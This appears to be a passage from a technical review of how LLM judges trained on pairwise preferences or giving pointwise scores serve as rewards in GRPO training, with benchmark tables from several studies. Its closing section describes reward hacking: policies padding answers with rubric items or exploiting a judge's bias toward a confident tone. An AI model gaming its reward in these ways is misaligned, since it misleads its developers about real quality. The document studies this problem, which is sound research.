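All of these runs used the extra calls for separate criteria, so they don't show what averaging several independent scores of the whole answer would achieve. Huang and Zhou tested this averaging with an equal number of calls, and it performed better, but they were ranking conference papers and did not train a policy.

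## Pointwise judges trained on comparisons

Developers can use comparisons to train a judge that scores one answer at a time. Comparisons are easier to obtain than scores and perhaps more reliable. Policy training with such a judge needs only G calls per group, the same number as with any other pointwise judge.

### The classical reward model

This arrangement is older than language-model judges. Classical reward models learn from pairs but score one answer at a time. When someone chose answer $y_c$ over answer $y_r$, training adjusts the scores $r$ to minimise

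$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score gap into a Bradley–Terry win probability. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The supervision is pairwise, but the reward is pointwise.

Some developers prefer pairwise supervision even when they already have scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes projects that converted numerical ratings into pairs before training a reward model. In the evidence it cites, training on pairs worked better than fitting the scores directly for mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better for Atari games.

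Training a judge on pairs doesn't fully replace letting it see both answers when it judges. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained two models on preferences between images of vehicles, using the same frozen image network for both. The model that saw both images predicted 95% of the test preferences correctly, and the one that scored each image separately predicted 91%.

### J1: rewarding two scores in the right order

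A classical reward model outputs a score without an explanation. Newer judges write out their reasoning before the score, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of better and worse answers. For chat prompts, a language model produced the worse answer by altering the instruction and answering the altered version. For maths problems, the worse answer was an incorrect solution.

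The pointwise judge scored each of the two answers from 0 to 10 in a separate call. It received a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score and 0 otherwise, so nobody had to decide the correct score for each answer. GRPO used this reward to reinforce reasoning that led to the right order.

The researchers also trained pairwise judges on the same pairs. Their preferred measure is strict. It counts a pairwise judge as right only if it is right in both display orders, and it counts a pointwise tie as an error. The last two columns of the table use a lenient measure, which averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over both orders and gives half credit for pointwise ties.

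| Test | Size | Pairwise, strict | Pointwise, strict | Pairwise, lenient | Pointwise, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 8B | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness | 70B | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench | 8B | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench | 70B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

The pointwise judge leads on the strict measure mainly because it ties less often than the pairwise judge reverses itself. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs of checkable answers, the 8B pairwise judge reversed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs when the answers were swapped, while the pointwise judge tied on 9.4%. A reward that averages both orders counts a reversal or a tie as half a win, so the lenient measure is the better guide for GRPO. On that measure, the two formats score about the same on PPE Correctness. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, too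 few to settle differences of two or three points.

Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the 70B pointwise judge's strict accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. Breaking ties at random would have produced about 6.9 of those 9.8 points. A majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts reached 73.7%.

The pointwise judge also left smaller gaps between good and bad answers than a pairwise version that gave scores. GRPO removes differences in scale, so the smaller gaps matter only if the noise did not shrink too. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a policy with either judge, so J1 provides evidence only about the judges' accuracy.

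### IRPM: comparing groups of judgments

J1 gives both scores the same reward, even when only one of them was unreasonable. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each judgment separately. Its judge scores the chosen and rejected answers four times each, writing a new critique for every score. A score for the chosen answer earns +1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's mean by more than a margin $\delta$, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it falls below the chosen answer's mean by more than $\delta$.

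| Answer | Scores | Rewards, $\delta = 0$ | Rewards, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (mean 6.75) | 8, 7, 7, 5 | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Rejected (mean 5.5) | 7, 6, 5, 4 | −1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

GRPO then computes advantages within each set of four. In this example, it discourages the critique that led to a 5 for the chosen answer and the one that led to a 7 for the rejected answer. The margin is 1 if annotators called the chosen answer "much better" and 0 if they called it "better". The researchers left out pairs with weaker preferences because including them lowered accuracy by about two points.

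They also trained a classical reward model and a pairwise judge on the same 21,000 pairs, starting from the same 32B model:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical reward model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

IRPM and the pairwise judge have almost equal averages, but each leads on one of the two tests. The pairwise judge leads by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, which has about 4,000 samples and tests whether a judge notices subtle changes in content. IRPM leads on JudgeBench by about 12 pairs. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that seeing both answers still helps with small differences, but weak evidence that pointwise scoring helps with hard questions.

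A pointwise judge can make up for not seeing the other answer by using extra calls, at least on RM-Bench. Averaging two scores per answer raised IRPM's accuracy to 84.0%. Its tie rate fell from 5.1% to 1.5%, which could explain at most 1.8 points of the gain because ties already received half credit. The rest came from correcting pairs in the wrong order. For a group of eight answers, scoring each one twice takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 28. Over all the benchmarks, IRPM tied on 8.2% of pairs with one score per answer and 0.47% with eight.

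Song and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B on general reasoning questions. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with the pairwise judge RRM or with Skywork, a classical reward model. With four scores per answer, accuracy reached 56.6%, which also beat the result with RM-R1, another pairwise judge, at a similar compute budget. The judges had different training data, so format may not explain the ranking. MMLU-Pro questions have correct answers, so the result may not carry over to non-verifiable tasks.

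A separate timing test used the same base model, data and hardware for three kinds of judge:

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Classical reward model | 21 hours | 38 hours |
| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 hours | 108 hours |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise judge but saved 61 hours in policy training. A developer who reuses IRPM to train another policy saves that time again without retraining the judge.

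### Why a smoother reward fails

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) criticizes rewards such as J1's as heuristics because they encourage the judge to rank responses correctly but are not derived from a probability model of preferences in which the judge's reasoning is a hidden variable.

A natural alternative is to reward each score with its average Bradley–Terry probability of being on the correct side of the other answer's scores. Song and colleagues derived this reward and tested it with GRPO, but training collapsed. The reward keeps growing after the order is right: a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. In the classical loss, the gradient that widens the gap shrinks as the gap grows. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can make the gradient large again, and the scores move towards the ends of the scale.

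Bai and colleagues, who train judges for generated images, found the same polarisation. Their solution resembles IRPM's. A score receives a reward of 1 if it exceeds the other group's mean by a set margin, and a wider gap adds nothing. These failures involve one combination of reward and optimiser, so they don't refute the theoretical objection, but they show that a reward closer to the Bradley–Terry model can work worse in practice.

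### RUBRIC-ARROW: training the rubric as well

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, train two 8B models, one that writes a rubric for the prompt and one that scores an answer against it. After a warm-up on examples labelled by GPT-5-mini, training alternates between two phases:

1. The rubric writer stays fixed, and the judge scores both answers several times. Each score earns 1 if it is on the correct side of the other answer's average.
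2. The judge stays fixed, and the writer proposes several rubrics. A rubric earns +1 if the judge scores the chosen answer higher with it and −1 otherwise. The shortest successful rubric can earn a small bonus, which discourages padding.

Comparing a score with an average makes the training signal less noisy. If the quality gap is $\Delta$ and each score has noise $\sigma$, then with $n$ scores per answer the chance of a correct comparison is

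$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

For a gap of 0.5 and noise of 1, this gives 64% with one score per answer and 68% with six. More scores can't raise this above 69%, because the single score is still noisy.

To reduce ties, the method replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". This is similar to using a judge's expected score instead of its most likely score. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge tied on 140 of 488 pairs in one test and 115 of 444 in another. The probabilities ordered 98 of the 140 tied pairs correctly in the first test. In the second, they ordered 68 of the 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random probabilities.

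Across ten benchmark measures, the finished judge averaged 73.1%. The untrained base model averaged 57.3% when it used rubrics to score responses individually and 58.9% when it used them to compare responses. The warm-up alone raised the pointwise average to 69.3%, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from imitating GPT-5-mini's labels and the rest from the preference-based training. RM-R1, a pairwise judge of similar size, averaged 61.7%, but it started from a different model and used different data.

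### Reasons to score at reward time

Bai and colleagues give two reasons for using pairwise data to train a judge but pointwise scores to train the policy. First, they measured order effects in pairwise judges, which could give the policy contradictory rewards. Second, scoring allows larger groups. They train some image models with groups of 24, where comparing every pair would take 276 comparisons instead of 24 scores.

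They trained their judge on about 48,000 annotated examples and then on about 4,000 preference pairs. On two tests of image generation, its tie rates were 12.2% and 20.7%, down from 40.9% and 56.6% for the untrained model. With half credit for ties, its accuracy was 68.4% and 63.9%, of which the preference pairs contributed only 0.7 and 1.1 points. The untrained model had already reached about the same accuracy, 66.1% and 64.5%, by comparing the images directly.

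### Accuracy on pairs and usefulness as a reward

A more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Jiang and colleagues used several judges as GRPO rewards for Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the policy's results on instruction following and chat:

| Judge | Judge's benchmark accuracy | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 73.1% | 65.4 |
| RIFL, another rubric-based judge | 71.7% | 61.9 |
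| RUBRIC-ARROW, warm-up only | 69.3% | 63.6 |

RIFL was more accurate than the warm-up judge but produced a weaker policy. The policy trained with RM-R1 as the judge averaged 63.2. It won more chat comparisons than the policy trained with RUBRIC-ARROW (53.2% against 50.9%) but fell behind after adjusting for length (42.7% against 49.3%), so some of its apparent advantage probably came from longer answers.

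Bai and colleagues' 9B judge was more accurate than EditScore, a 72B pointwise judge, on every editing benchmark they report. Yet when each judge supplied the reward for training the same image editor, the resulting editors performed almost identically, scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on one test.

One likely reason is that benchmark pairs differ from the pairs in a GRPO group. J1's worse answers respond to an altered instruction, and IRPM's training data exclude weak preferences. The rollouts in a GRPO group come from one policy and are often much closer in quality. A judge can do well on clear pairs and still rank such a group badly, so a better test would use pairs sampled from the policy the judge is meant to train.

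### What a pointwise judge still lacks

A pointwise judge can partly make up for the lack of a second response by writing its own answer for comparison. J1's instructions are to describe an ideal answer, with an example if possible, and compare the response with it. This should help when the judge knows what a good answer contains, but it can't expose the judge's own misunderstandings, as a second response sometimes can.

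A shared rubric can restore the common standard that comparison provides. RUBRIC-ARROW generates its rubric from the prompt alone, so every rollout in a group can be scored on the same criteria. Bai and colleagues' judge generates its rubric after receiving the image, so the criteria fit each image more closely, but two images for the same prompt may be scored on different criteria.

Pairwise labels also leave out information that scores or rubric verdicts would provide. Xie and colleagues point out that verdicts on each criterion determine which answer is better overall, but one cannot infer from a preference which criteria an answer met. One also cannot infer whether either answer was good, so a developer who wants to use J1 or IRPM to discard groups below a minimum score should first check the judge's scale against human scores.

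Developers who have collected pairs can also train both kinds of judge. *PaTaRM* (2025), another method for training pointwise judges from pairs, notes that many pairwise judges need a second answer to compare against, which limits where they can be used. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production system for chat characters, works around this by using pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning. Its developers trained a pointwise and a pairwise model on the same preferences, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B, and use both to calculate win rates when they evaluate a new policy. The pairwise model therefore needs to run only during evaluation, where it can reveal some gains that exist only in the pointwise model's scores.

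## Training experiments that compare the two kinds of reward

Training on rewards from a judge that does well on benchmark pairs can still produce a weak policy. The most direct evidence therefore comes from experiments that train the same starting policy with each kind of reward and test the resulting policies. Five studies come close to this design.

| Study | Policy | Judge that supplied the reward | Training prompts | Evaluator |
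|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Max | 1,626 travel requests | Qwen3-Max and Claude-4-Sonnet |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Research questions | Same as the judge |
| *RankBuffer* | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B | 1,000 chat prompts | Same as the judge |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 2,560 chat prompts | Same as the judge |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama models of 3B and 8B | 7,500 open-ended prompts | Answer keys on two of five tests |

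Each study reports better results from training on comparisons than on scores, but the size of the lead varies widely. Zhang and colleagues' travel-planning agent won 16.4% of its comparisons with a reference plan after training on scores, and 41.8% after training on seeded tournaments. *RankBuffer*, which ranks rollouts with the help of stored answers, reports a lead of 3.83 points out of 100 over the best score-based method. Some of this variation comes from differences between the runs other than whether the judge saw one answer or two.

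### One score or one verdict per pair

The simplest experiment keeps GRPO, the judge and the rubric fixed and changes only the form of the judgment. The judge either gives each rollout one overall score or gives each pair of rollouts one overall verdict, and each rollout's verdicts are converted into a win rate. Three of the studies test both versions, with eight rollouts per prompt, mostly as baselines for a more elaborate method.

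| Study | Overall score | All-pairs win rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RankBuffer* | 53.06 | 57.71 | 4.65 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 54.77 | 61.79 | 7.02 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.28 | 48.04 | 9.76 |
| Yang and colleagues, one pass through the data | 38.60 | 46.25 | 7.65 |
| Yang and colleagues, two passes | 32.14 | 50.57 | 18.43 |

The first three rows are averages over four chat and writing benchmarks, and the last two are scores on Deep Research Bench. Training on win rates gave better results in every row. The 18-point lead is partly due to the run trained on pointwise scores losing all its gains and finishing level with the untrained policy's 32.13.

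Other ways of using scores did better. When Yang and colleagues' judge scored each criterion separately, GRPO reached 42.79 after one pass, 3.46 points behind all pairs. After two passes, the best score-based method was GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each part of the reward before adding the parts together. It reached 50.71, level with all pairs. But GDPO had trailed GRPO after the first pass, at 40.61, so a developer could not easily have known which score-based method to choose.

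The optimiser can matter more than the judging format. In *RankBuffer*, using overall scores as the reward gave an average of 45.60 with Dr. GRPO and 53.44 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with looser clipping and a penalty for overlong answers. That difference of nearly eight points exceeds the gap between scores and win rates. The comparison methods all used GRPO, and the study did not test whether DAPO would improve them too.

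### Other differences between the runs

Even the simple experiment changes more than what the judge sees. Yang and colleagues add 1 to the reward of every correctly formatted rollout. Scores and win rates can both range from 0 to 1, but scores often cluster more tightly than win rates, so the same bonus has more influence when the reward is a score.

Suppose seven correctly formatted rollouts have scores from 0.75 to 0.87 in steps of 0.02, and one badly formatted rollout scores 0.80. A pairwise judge ranks all eight in the same order as their scores.

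| Rollout | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Best formatted | 0.55 | 1.29 |
| Worst formatted | 0.20 | −0.77 |
| Badly formatted | −2.63 | −1.95 |

Training on scores encourages all seven formatted rollouts almost equally, while training on win rates discourages the three weakest. Both judges rank the rollouts in the same order, so the difference comes entirely from the scale of the reward. Stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 before adding the bonus would remove most of this difference.

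Yang and colleagues say that some rollouts break the required format early in training, so this probably affected their results. GDPO's strong finish fits the explanation, because it standardises the parts of the reward separately, which prevents the formatting bonus from swamping the scores. The lead in the simple experiment was also smallest in *RankBuffer*, which used a formatting bonus of only 0.2 and rewards from −1 to 1. But the studies differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

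Shen and colleagues provide the cleanest test of pairwise against pointwise judging. Their method normally combines a matrix of pairwise win rates on each criterion into one reward. When they kept the same formula but filled the matrix with pointwise scores, the average result fell from 63.02 to 57.86.

Comparing answers in that test took about three to five times as many judge calls as scoring them. However, the version of the method that uses one call per pair for all criteria reached 62.23 with about as many calls as scoring. So about 4.4 of the 5.2 points remain when the number of calls is similar, though each comparison call still processes two answers.

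The test is imperfect because the formula treats the two kinds of matrix differently. If scores run from 7 to 9 on one criterion and from 3 to 9 on another, the second criterion has nearly four times as much influence, before any weighting for importance. With win rates from strict rankings, the two criteria would count equally. Some of the 5.2 points may therefore come from a better balance between criteria rather than a more accurate order.

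Converting the results to ranks does not explain the lead. When Shen and colleagues tried Choi and colleagues' method, which keeps only the order of the scores, it did worse than GRPO with both policies (53.53 against 54.77, and 34.85 against 38.28). Converting win rates to ranks also slightly lowered the average for both policies, and did so again in *RankBuffer*. If the lead came from discarding the size of the gaps, these conversions should have helped.

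The scoring runs in these three studies could also have been stronger. The judge gave each rollout or criterion a single score, and no run used the expected score to break ties. The judges were general-purpose models, not pointwise judges trained on preferences like the one Song and colleagues built. The table therefore shows a lead over ordinary scoring, which better scoring would probably reduce.

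### The travel agents

Zhang and colleagues report the most striking result, but their experiment changes more variables than the others do. Their pairwise judge read whole trajectories, whereas their pointwise judge read only the answers. The evaluators then graded both the reasoning and the answer, but only the pairwise runs had trained the agent on its reasoning.

On average, the agent won 16.4% of its comparisons both before and after reinforcement learning on pointwise scores. A second algorithm, GSPO, raised this only to 17.2%. These results are a poor measure of what scoring can do, because giving the judge better instructions or more informative input might fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to scores that were too close together, but they didn't test a pointwise judge that read the whole trajectory.

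The 41.8% result also depends on a large group. The same seeded tournament reached 32.5% with G = 8 and 20.8% with G = 2. When G = 2, GRPO uses only the ranking of the two rollouts, but a single comparison, made in both orders, was still enough for some improvement. All five ways of arranging the comparisons did better than scoring, even the one that compared each rollout once with the greedy answer, which reached 27.8%.

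The test has 250 travel requests, so a win rate near one-third has a standard error of about three points. The lead over scoring is much too large to be explained by which requests were in the test. Three tournament formats (seeded bracket, double elimination and all pairs) finished within three points of each other, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the agents searched the web and wrote reports. The agent trained on tournaments won 64.3% of its comparisons and the one trained on scores won 25.2%, but these figures exclude unfinished reports. The tournament-trained agent finished 99 of 100 reports, while the score-trained agent finished only 17, down from 32 before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unfinished reports to the agents running out of room in their context windows.

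If an unfinished report counts as a loss, the win rates become about 64% and 4%. Much of that gap comes from learning to finish reports. A program can detect an unfinished report, so a fixed penalty might have closed part of the gap without any comparisons.

The third experiment, which used writing tasks without tools, is harder to dismiss. Ten measures from three benchmarks, all of which give scores, averaged 72.17 before reinforcement learning, 73.60 after training on scores and 80.30 after training on tournaments. But the two trained policies both scored 79.1 on open-ended questions from HelloBench.

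Zhang and colleagues also tested their method at Amap, Alibaba's map service, where a core business measure for complex travel requests rose from 69% to 80%. This suggests that the gains carry over to real requests. It provides little evidence about whether comparing responses works better than scoring them, because the reported figures don't include a model trained on scores from the same data.

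### One run per method

Training runs can differ by chance, even with the same reward. Yang and colleagues say their results come from single runs unless otherwise noted. They tested repeated knockouts in ten settings, with heats of two or four and one to eight repeats of the knockout.

| Repeats | Heats of two, one pass | Heats of two, two passes | Heats of four, one pass | Heats of four, two passes |
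|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The results vary irregularly with the number of repeats. They should rise and then level off, because more repeats should make the reward less noisy. Eight repeats with heats of four gave the worst result after one pass and the best after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different tournaments suit different stages of training, but chance would produce the same kind of pattern.

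The best knockout setting beat all pairs by 6.03 points after one pass and 4.52 after two, but these leads compare the best of ten knockout runs with a single all-pairs run. The ten knockout runs averaged 47.15 after one pass, with a standard deviation of 3.93. If the settings made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, the best of ten would be expected to score about 53.2, slightly more than the actual best of 52.28. After two passes, the same calculation gives 56.6, and the actual best was 55.09. On average, knockouts beat all pairs by only about one point after both one and two passes, so this experiment is weak evidence that knockouts are better.

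The tournament runs' lead over the scoring runs is more convincing. After one pass, seven of the ten tournament runs did better than the best of the five scoring runs, and the tournament average was 8 points higher than the scoring average. After two passes, six did better than the best scoring run, and the gap between the averages was 12 points.

Yang and colleagues also evaluated each policy three times with another judge. The overall results had standard deviations of 0.1 or less, which they take as a sign that the improvements are stable. But these repeats measure only how much the evaluator varies when it grades the same trained policy, not how much the results would vary between training runs. Even the evaluator's variation may be larger than 0.1, because a separate evaluation of the policy trained on two knockouts gave 42.02, about six standard deviations above the average of 41.45.

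*RankBuffer* and Shen and colleagues also report one result per method. Liu and colleagues repeated their training five times to test a way of removing preference cycles, and their results on one benchmark had a standard deviation of about 1. If the runs in *RankBuffer* varied by a similar amount, its lead of 4.65 for win rates over scores would be about three times the difference expected by chance. But its three best comparison methods, with averages of 57.27, 57.47 and 57.71, would be too close to rank.

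Three of these studies are not independent, so their agreement is not as good a substitute for repeated runs as it would normally be. Zixuan Yang and Zihan Shen, who are each first author on one of them, contributed to each other's papers, and the code for *RankBuffer* is on the same GitHub account as Yang and colleagues' code. A weakness in how one team sets up its scoring runs could affect all three.

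### Evaluation by a different judge

Evaluating policies with the training judge doesn't automatically favour pairwise comparisons, because the policies trained on pointwise scores learned from the same judge. However, if a policy learns the judge's preferences more efficiently from comparisons, it also learns the judge's mistakes, and both would look like improvement when that judge evaluates it.

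Yang and colleagues checked for this by having Qwen3-30B grade the policies that had trained for one pass with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

| Reward | Graded by the training judge | Graded by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| One overall score | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| Separate scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| Separate scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
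| One knockout | 42.40 | 38.64 |
| Two knockouts | 51.01 | 42.02 |
| Three knockouts | 52.28 | 38.71 |
| Four knockouts | 46.33 | 43.06 |

Under the second judge, every comparison method still beat every scoring method, so fitting the training judge's particular preferences can't explain the whole lead. But the best scoring method under the first judge became the worst under the second. The all-pairs method's lead over the best scoring method fell from 3.46 to 1.97 points, and four knockouts overtook three. Both evaluators belong to the Qwen family, so they may share some preferences.

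The researchers also tested the policies on HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical tasks. The untrained policy scored 47.26, the best pointwise scoring method 50.55, all pairs 51.69 and the best knockout setting 52.54. The pairwise methods' lead of one or two points was smaller than on the research reports, but training also improved results less on this test, whatever the reward. Scoring achieved 62% of the best knockout's improvement here and 53% on the research reports after one pass, so the lead shrank only modestly relative to the improvement from training.

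### Benchmarks that compare and benchmarks that score

A policy trained on comparisons might have an advantage on tests that also compare answers. In Arena-Hard v2, as *SPARD* (2026) describes it, a judge compares answers to 500 difficult prompts with a baseline model's answers to produce a win rate. AlpacaEval 2 also compares answers with those of a fixed model. WritingBench instead scores each answer from 0 to 10, which *UniCreative* (2026) converts to a 100-point scale. WildBench offers both kinds of measure, and neither Shen and colleagues nor *RankBuffer* says which one was used.

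When Shen and colleagues applied the same formula to scores and comparisons, the lead of comparisons over scores depended heavily on the benchmark. Comparisons led by 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.3 on Arena-Hard v2, 1.4 on WildBench and 1.9 on WritingBench. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 63% of the average lead. A developer who cared only about the WritingBench result might reasonably decide that the gain from comparisons was too small to justify using them.

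Points on different benchmarks are not equivalent. If a policy's answers are about as good as the opponent's, a small improvement can reverse many pairwise verdicts and raise the win rate by several points. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same improvement may leave most scores unchanged, especially if the judge gives nearly every answer an 8. A scored benchmark can therefore miss small improvements, just as a scored reward can.

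*RankBuffer* reports results for the untrained policy, so its leads can be measured against the improvement from training.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Overall score | All-pairs win rate | Lead in points | Lead as a share of the scoring run's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 31.11 | 72.73 | 82.92 | 10.19 | 24% |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 9.30 | 27.50 | 29.80 | 2.30 | 13% |
| WildBench | 37.23 | 46.57 | 49.41 | 2.84 | 30% |
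| WritingBench | 62.49 | 65.42 | 68.70 | 3.28 | 112% |

On WritingBench, training on scores gained 2.93 points and training on win rates gained 6.21, more than twice as much. By this measure, training on win rates has its largest advantage on WritingBench, the benchmark graded with scores. Its lead on Arena-Hard v2 is the least certain, because a win rate near 30% over 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points.

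In Zhang and colleagues' writing experiment, the tournament-trained policy also did better, averaging 77.5 on the six parts of WritingBench compared with 70.2 for the policy trained on scores. This lead is larger than in either of the other studies. The format of the test therefore seems to affect how large the lead looks, but there is little reason to think it causes the lead.

AlpacaEval 2 may also exaggerate the lead because judges often prefer longer answers, and the token counts in *RankBuffer* suggest that training on comparisons led the policy to write more. Neither *RankBuffer* nor Shen and colleagues report how long the trained policies' answers were, so how much of the lead came from length is unknown.

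### Tests with answer keys

Wang and colleagues trained a classical reward model and a pairwise judge that reasons before choosing, both on the same 40,500 human preferences. They trained their policy on open-ended prompts but also tested it on two benchmarks that don't need a judge, MMLU-Redux (knowledge questions) and MATH-500 (500 maths problems). The table gives the results for 8B reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers.

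| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Classical reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| All pairs | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Fixed references | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

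Training on all pairs gave better results than training with the classical reward model on both tests with answer keys. The same was true with 3B reward models and with policies that answered without reasoning, and the lead ranged from 1.6 to 4.6 points. A shared judge can't explain these results. For policies that reasoned first, however, training on all pairs with one verdict per pair slightly lowered the MMLU-Redux score, though it avoided most of the loss that came with the classical reward model. For policies that answered without reasoning, training on all pairs raised the score from 50.4 to 52.4 with the 3B judge and to 53.6 with the 8B judge.

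This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing two answers, because the pairwise judge had other advantages. It wrote out its reasoning, and it learned from the annotators' written explanations as well as their choices, while the classical model learned only from the choices. A fairer comparison would use a pointwise judge that also reasons and learns from the same explanations.

The third row of the table shows that a good pairwise judge isn't enough to outperform a classical reward model consistently. The method in that row uses the same judge as the two below it, but it compares each rollout with only one answer and uses the judge's probability as the reward. The resulting policy did worse than the one trained with the classical reward model on three of the five tests. Replacing the probabilities with win counts over several opponents raised every result. Taking a majority of eight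 votes per pair and resolving any cycles further raised the all-pairs result on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.7 to 40.0.

### Human readers

People have played only a small part in these evaluations. *Tournament Style RL* tests a method that scores each rollout by the share of fixed reference answers it beats. The automatic results favoured this method over existing approaches on four subjective tasks and with two models, and people who compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them agreed. This is good evidence that training on comparisons can produce improvements that people notice. It is weaker evidence about how comparisons perform against scores, because the existing approaches may not all have used scores.

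Zhang and colleagues found that their automatic evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. This makes it less likely that their agent had learned only to produce outputs that Qwen3-Max rates highly. But an agreement rate over all outputs can hide a bias toward one training method. If the automatic evaluators overrated the tournament-trained agent in most of the cases where they disagreed with humans, its true lead would be smaller.

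### Comparisons that did not help

The clearest contrary result also involves fixed references. In *RankBuffer*, a policy trained by comparing each rollout with seven fixed answers averaged 51.61, while one trained on ordinary scores averaged 53.06 with one-seventh as many judge calls. Wang and colleagues had found that comparing answers with fixed references worked at least as well as comparing all pairs on most tests.

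The source of the references probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues generated theirs with a fixed reference policy, while *RankBuffer* took them from a public collection of other models' answers, which soon became too easy to beat. In the version that updates its stored list, 82% of the top tenth of the list by the end of training were the policy's own answers that had beaten every stored answer. Once most rollouts beat all seven references, those rollouts receive the same reward.

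References can also give a pairwise judge information that a pointwise judge lacks. One baseline in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a judge that compares each rollout with a high-quality reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues found that a reference answer also improves a pointwise judge, so an experiment should give it to both. In the main version of *RankBuffer*, the judge is given answers by other models, but the judge in the scoring runs isn't. A version that starts with the policy's own answers avoids this problem. It averaged 55.34, which reduces the lead over the best scoring method from 3.83 to 1.90 points.

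Further experiments in *RankBuffer* show that much of its advantage over scoring methods comes from comparing the rollouts with each other. Normally the judge places each rollout between two stored answers and then ranks the rollouts that land in the same place. Without the second step, the average fell from 57.27 to 54.34, only 0.90 points above the best scoring method, and the results on WildBench and WritingBench were slightly below that method's.

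In the other experiment, the judge placed each rollout using only the labels of the stored answers, without seeing the answers themselves. This amounted to scoring the rollout on an unexplained scale. The judge still ranked rollouts that landed in the same place, but that did not make up for placing them wrongly. The result on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 82.80 to 51.93, below the 72.73 from ordinary scores.

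## How policies exploit each kind of judge

A policy can raise its reward without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Any systematic mistake by the judge makes this possible, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards.

The two judging formats seem likely to fail in different ways. A pointwise judge with a rubric gives credit for each rubric item an answer includes, so a policy can earn more reward by adding whichever items are easy to include, even if the answer gets worse. A pairwise judge has to choose between two answers, so when both do the task equally well, its choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as which one sounds more confident.

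Suppose eight rollouts are equally good, but one has a more confident tone. If a pointwise judge gives all eight a 9, the policy learns nothing from them. If a pairwise judge prefers the confident rollout every time and calls the others equal, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO. Pointwise scoring prevents this only when the scores tie exactly. If the developer uses expected scores, and the confident rollout gets 8.7 while the others get 8.6, its advantage is again 2.65 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

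### Adding what the rubric lists

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with a pointwise judge that marked each rubric item as met or not met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the items for which the policy had newly earned credit. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

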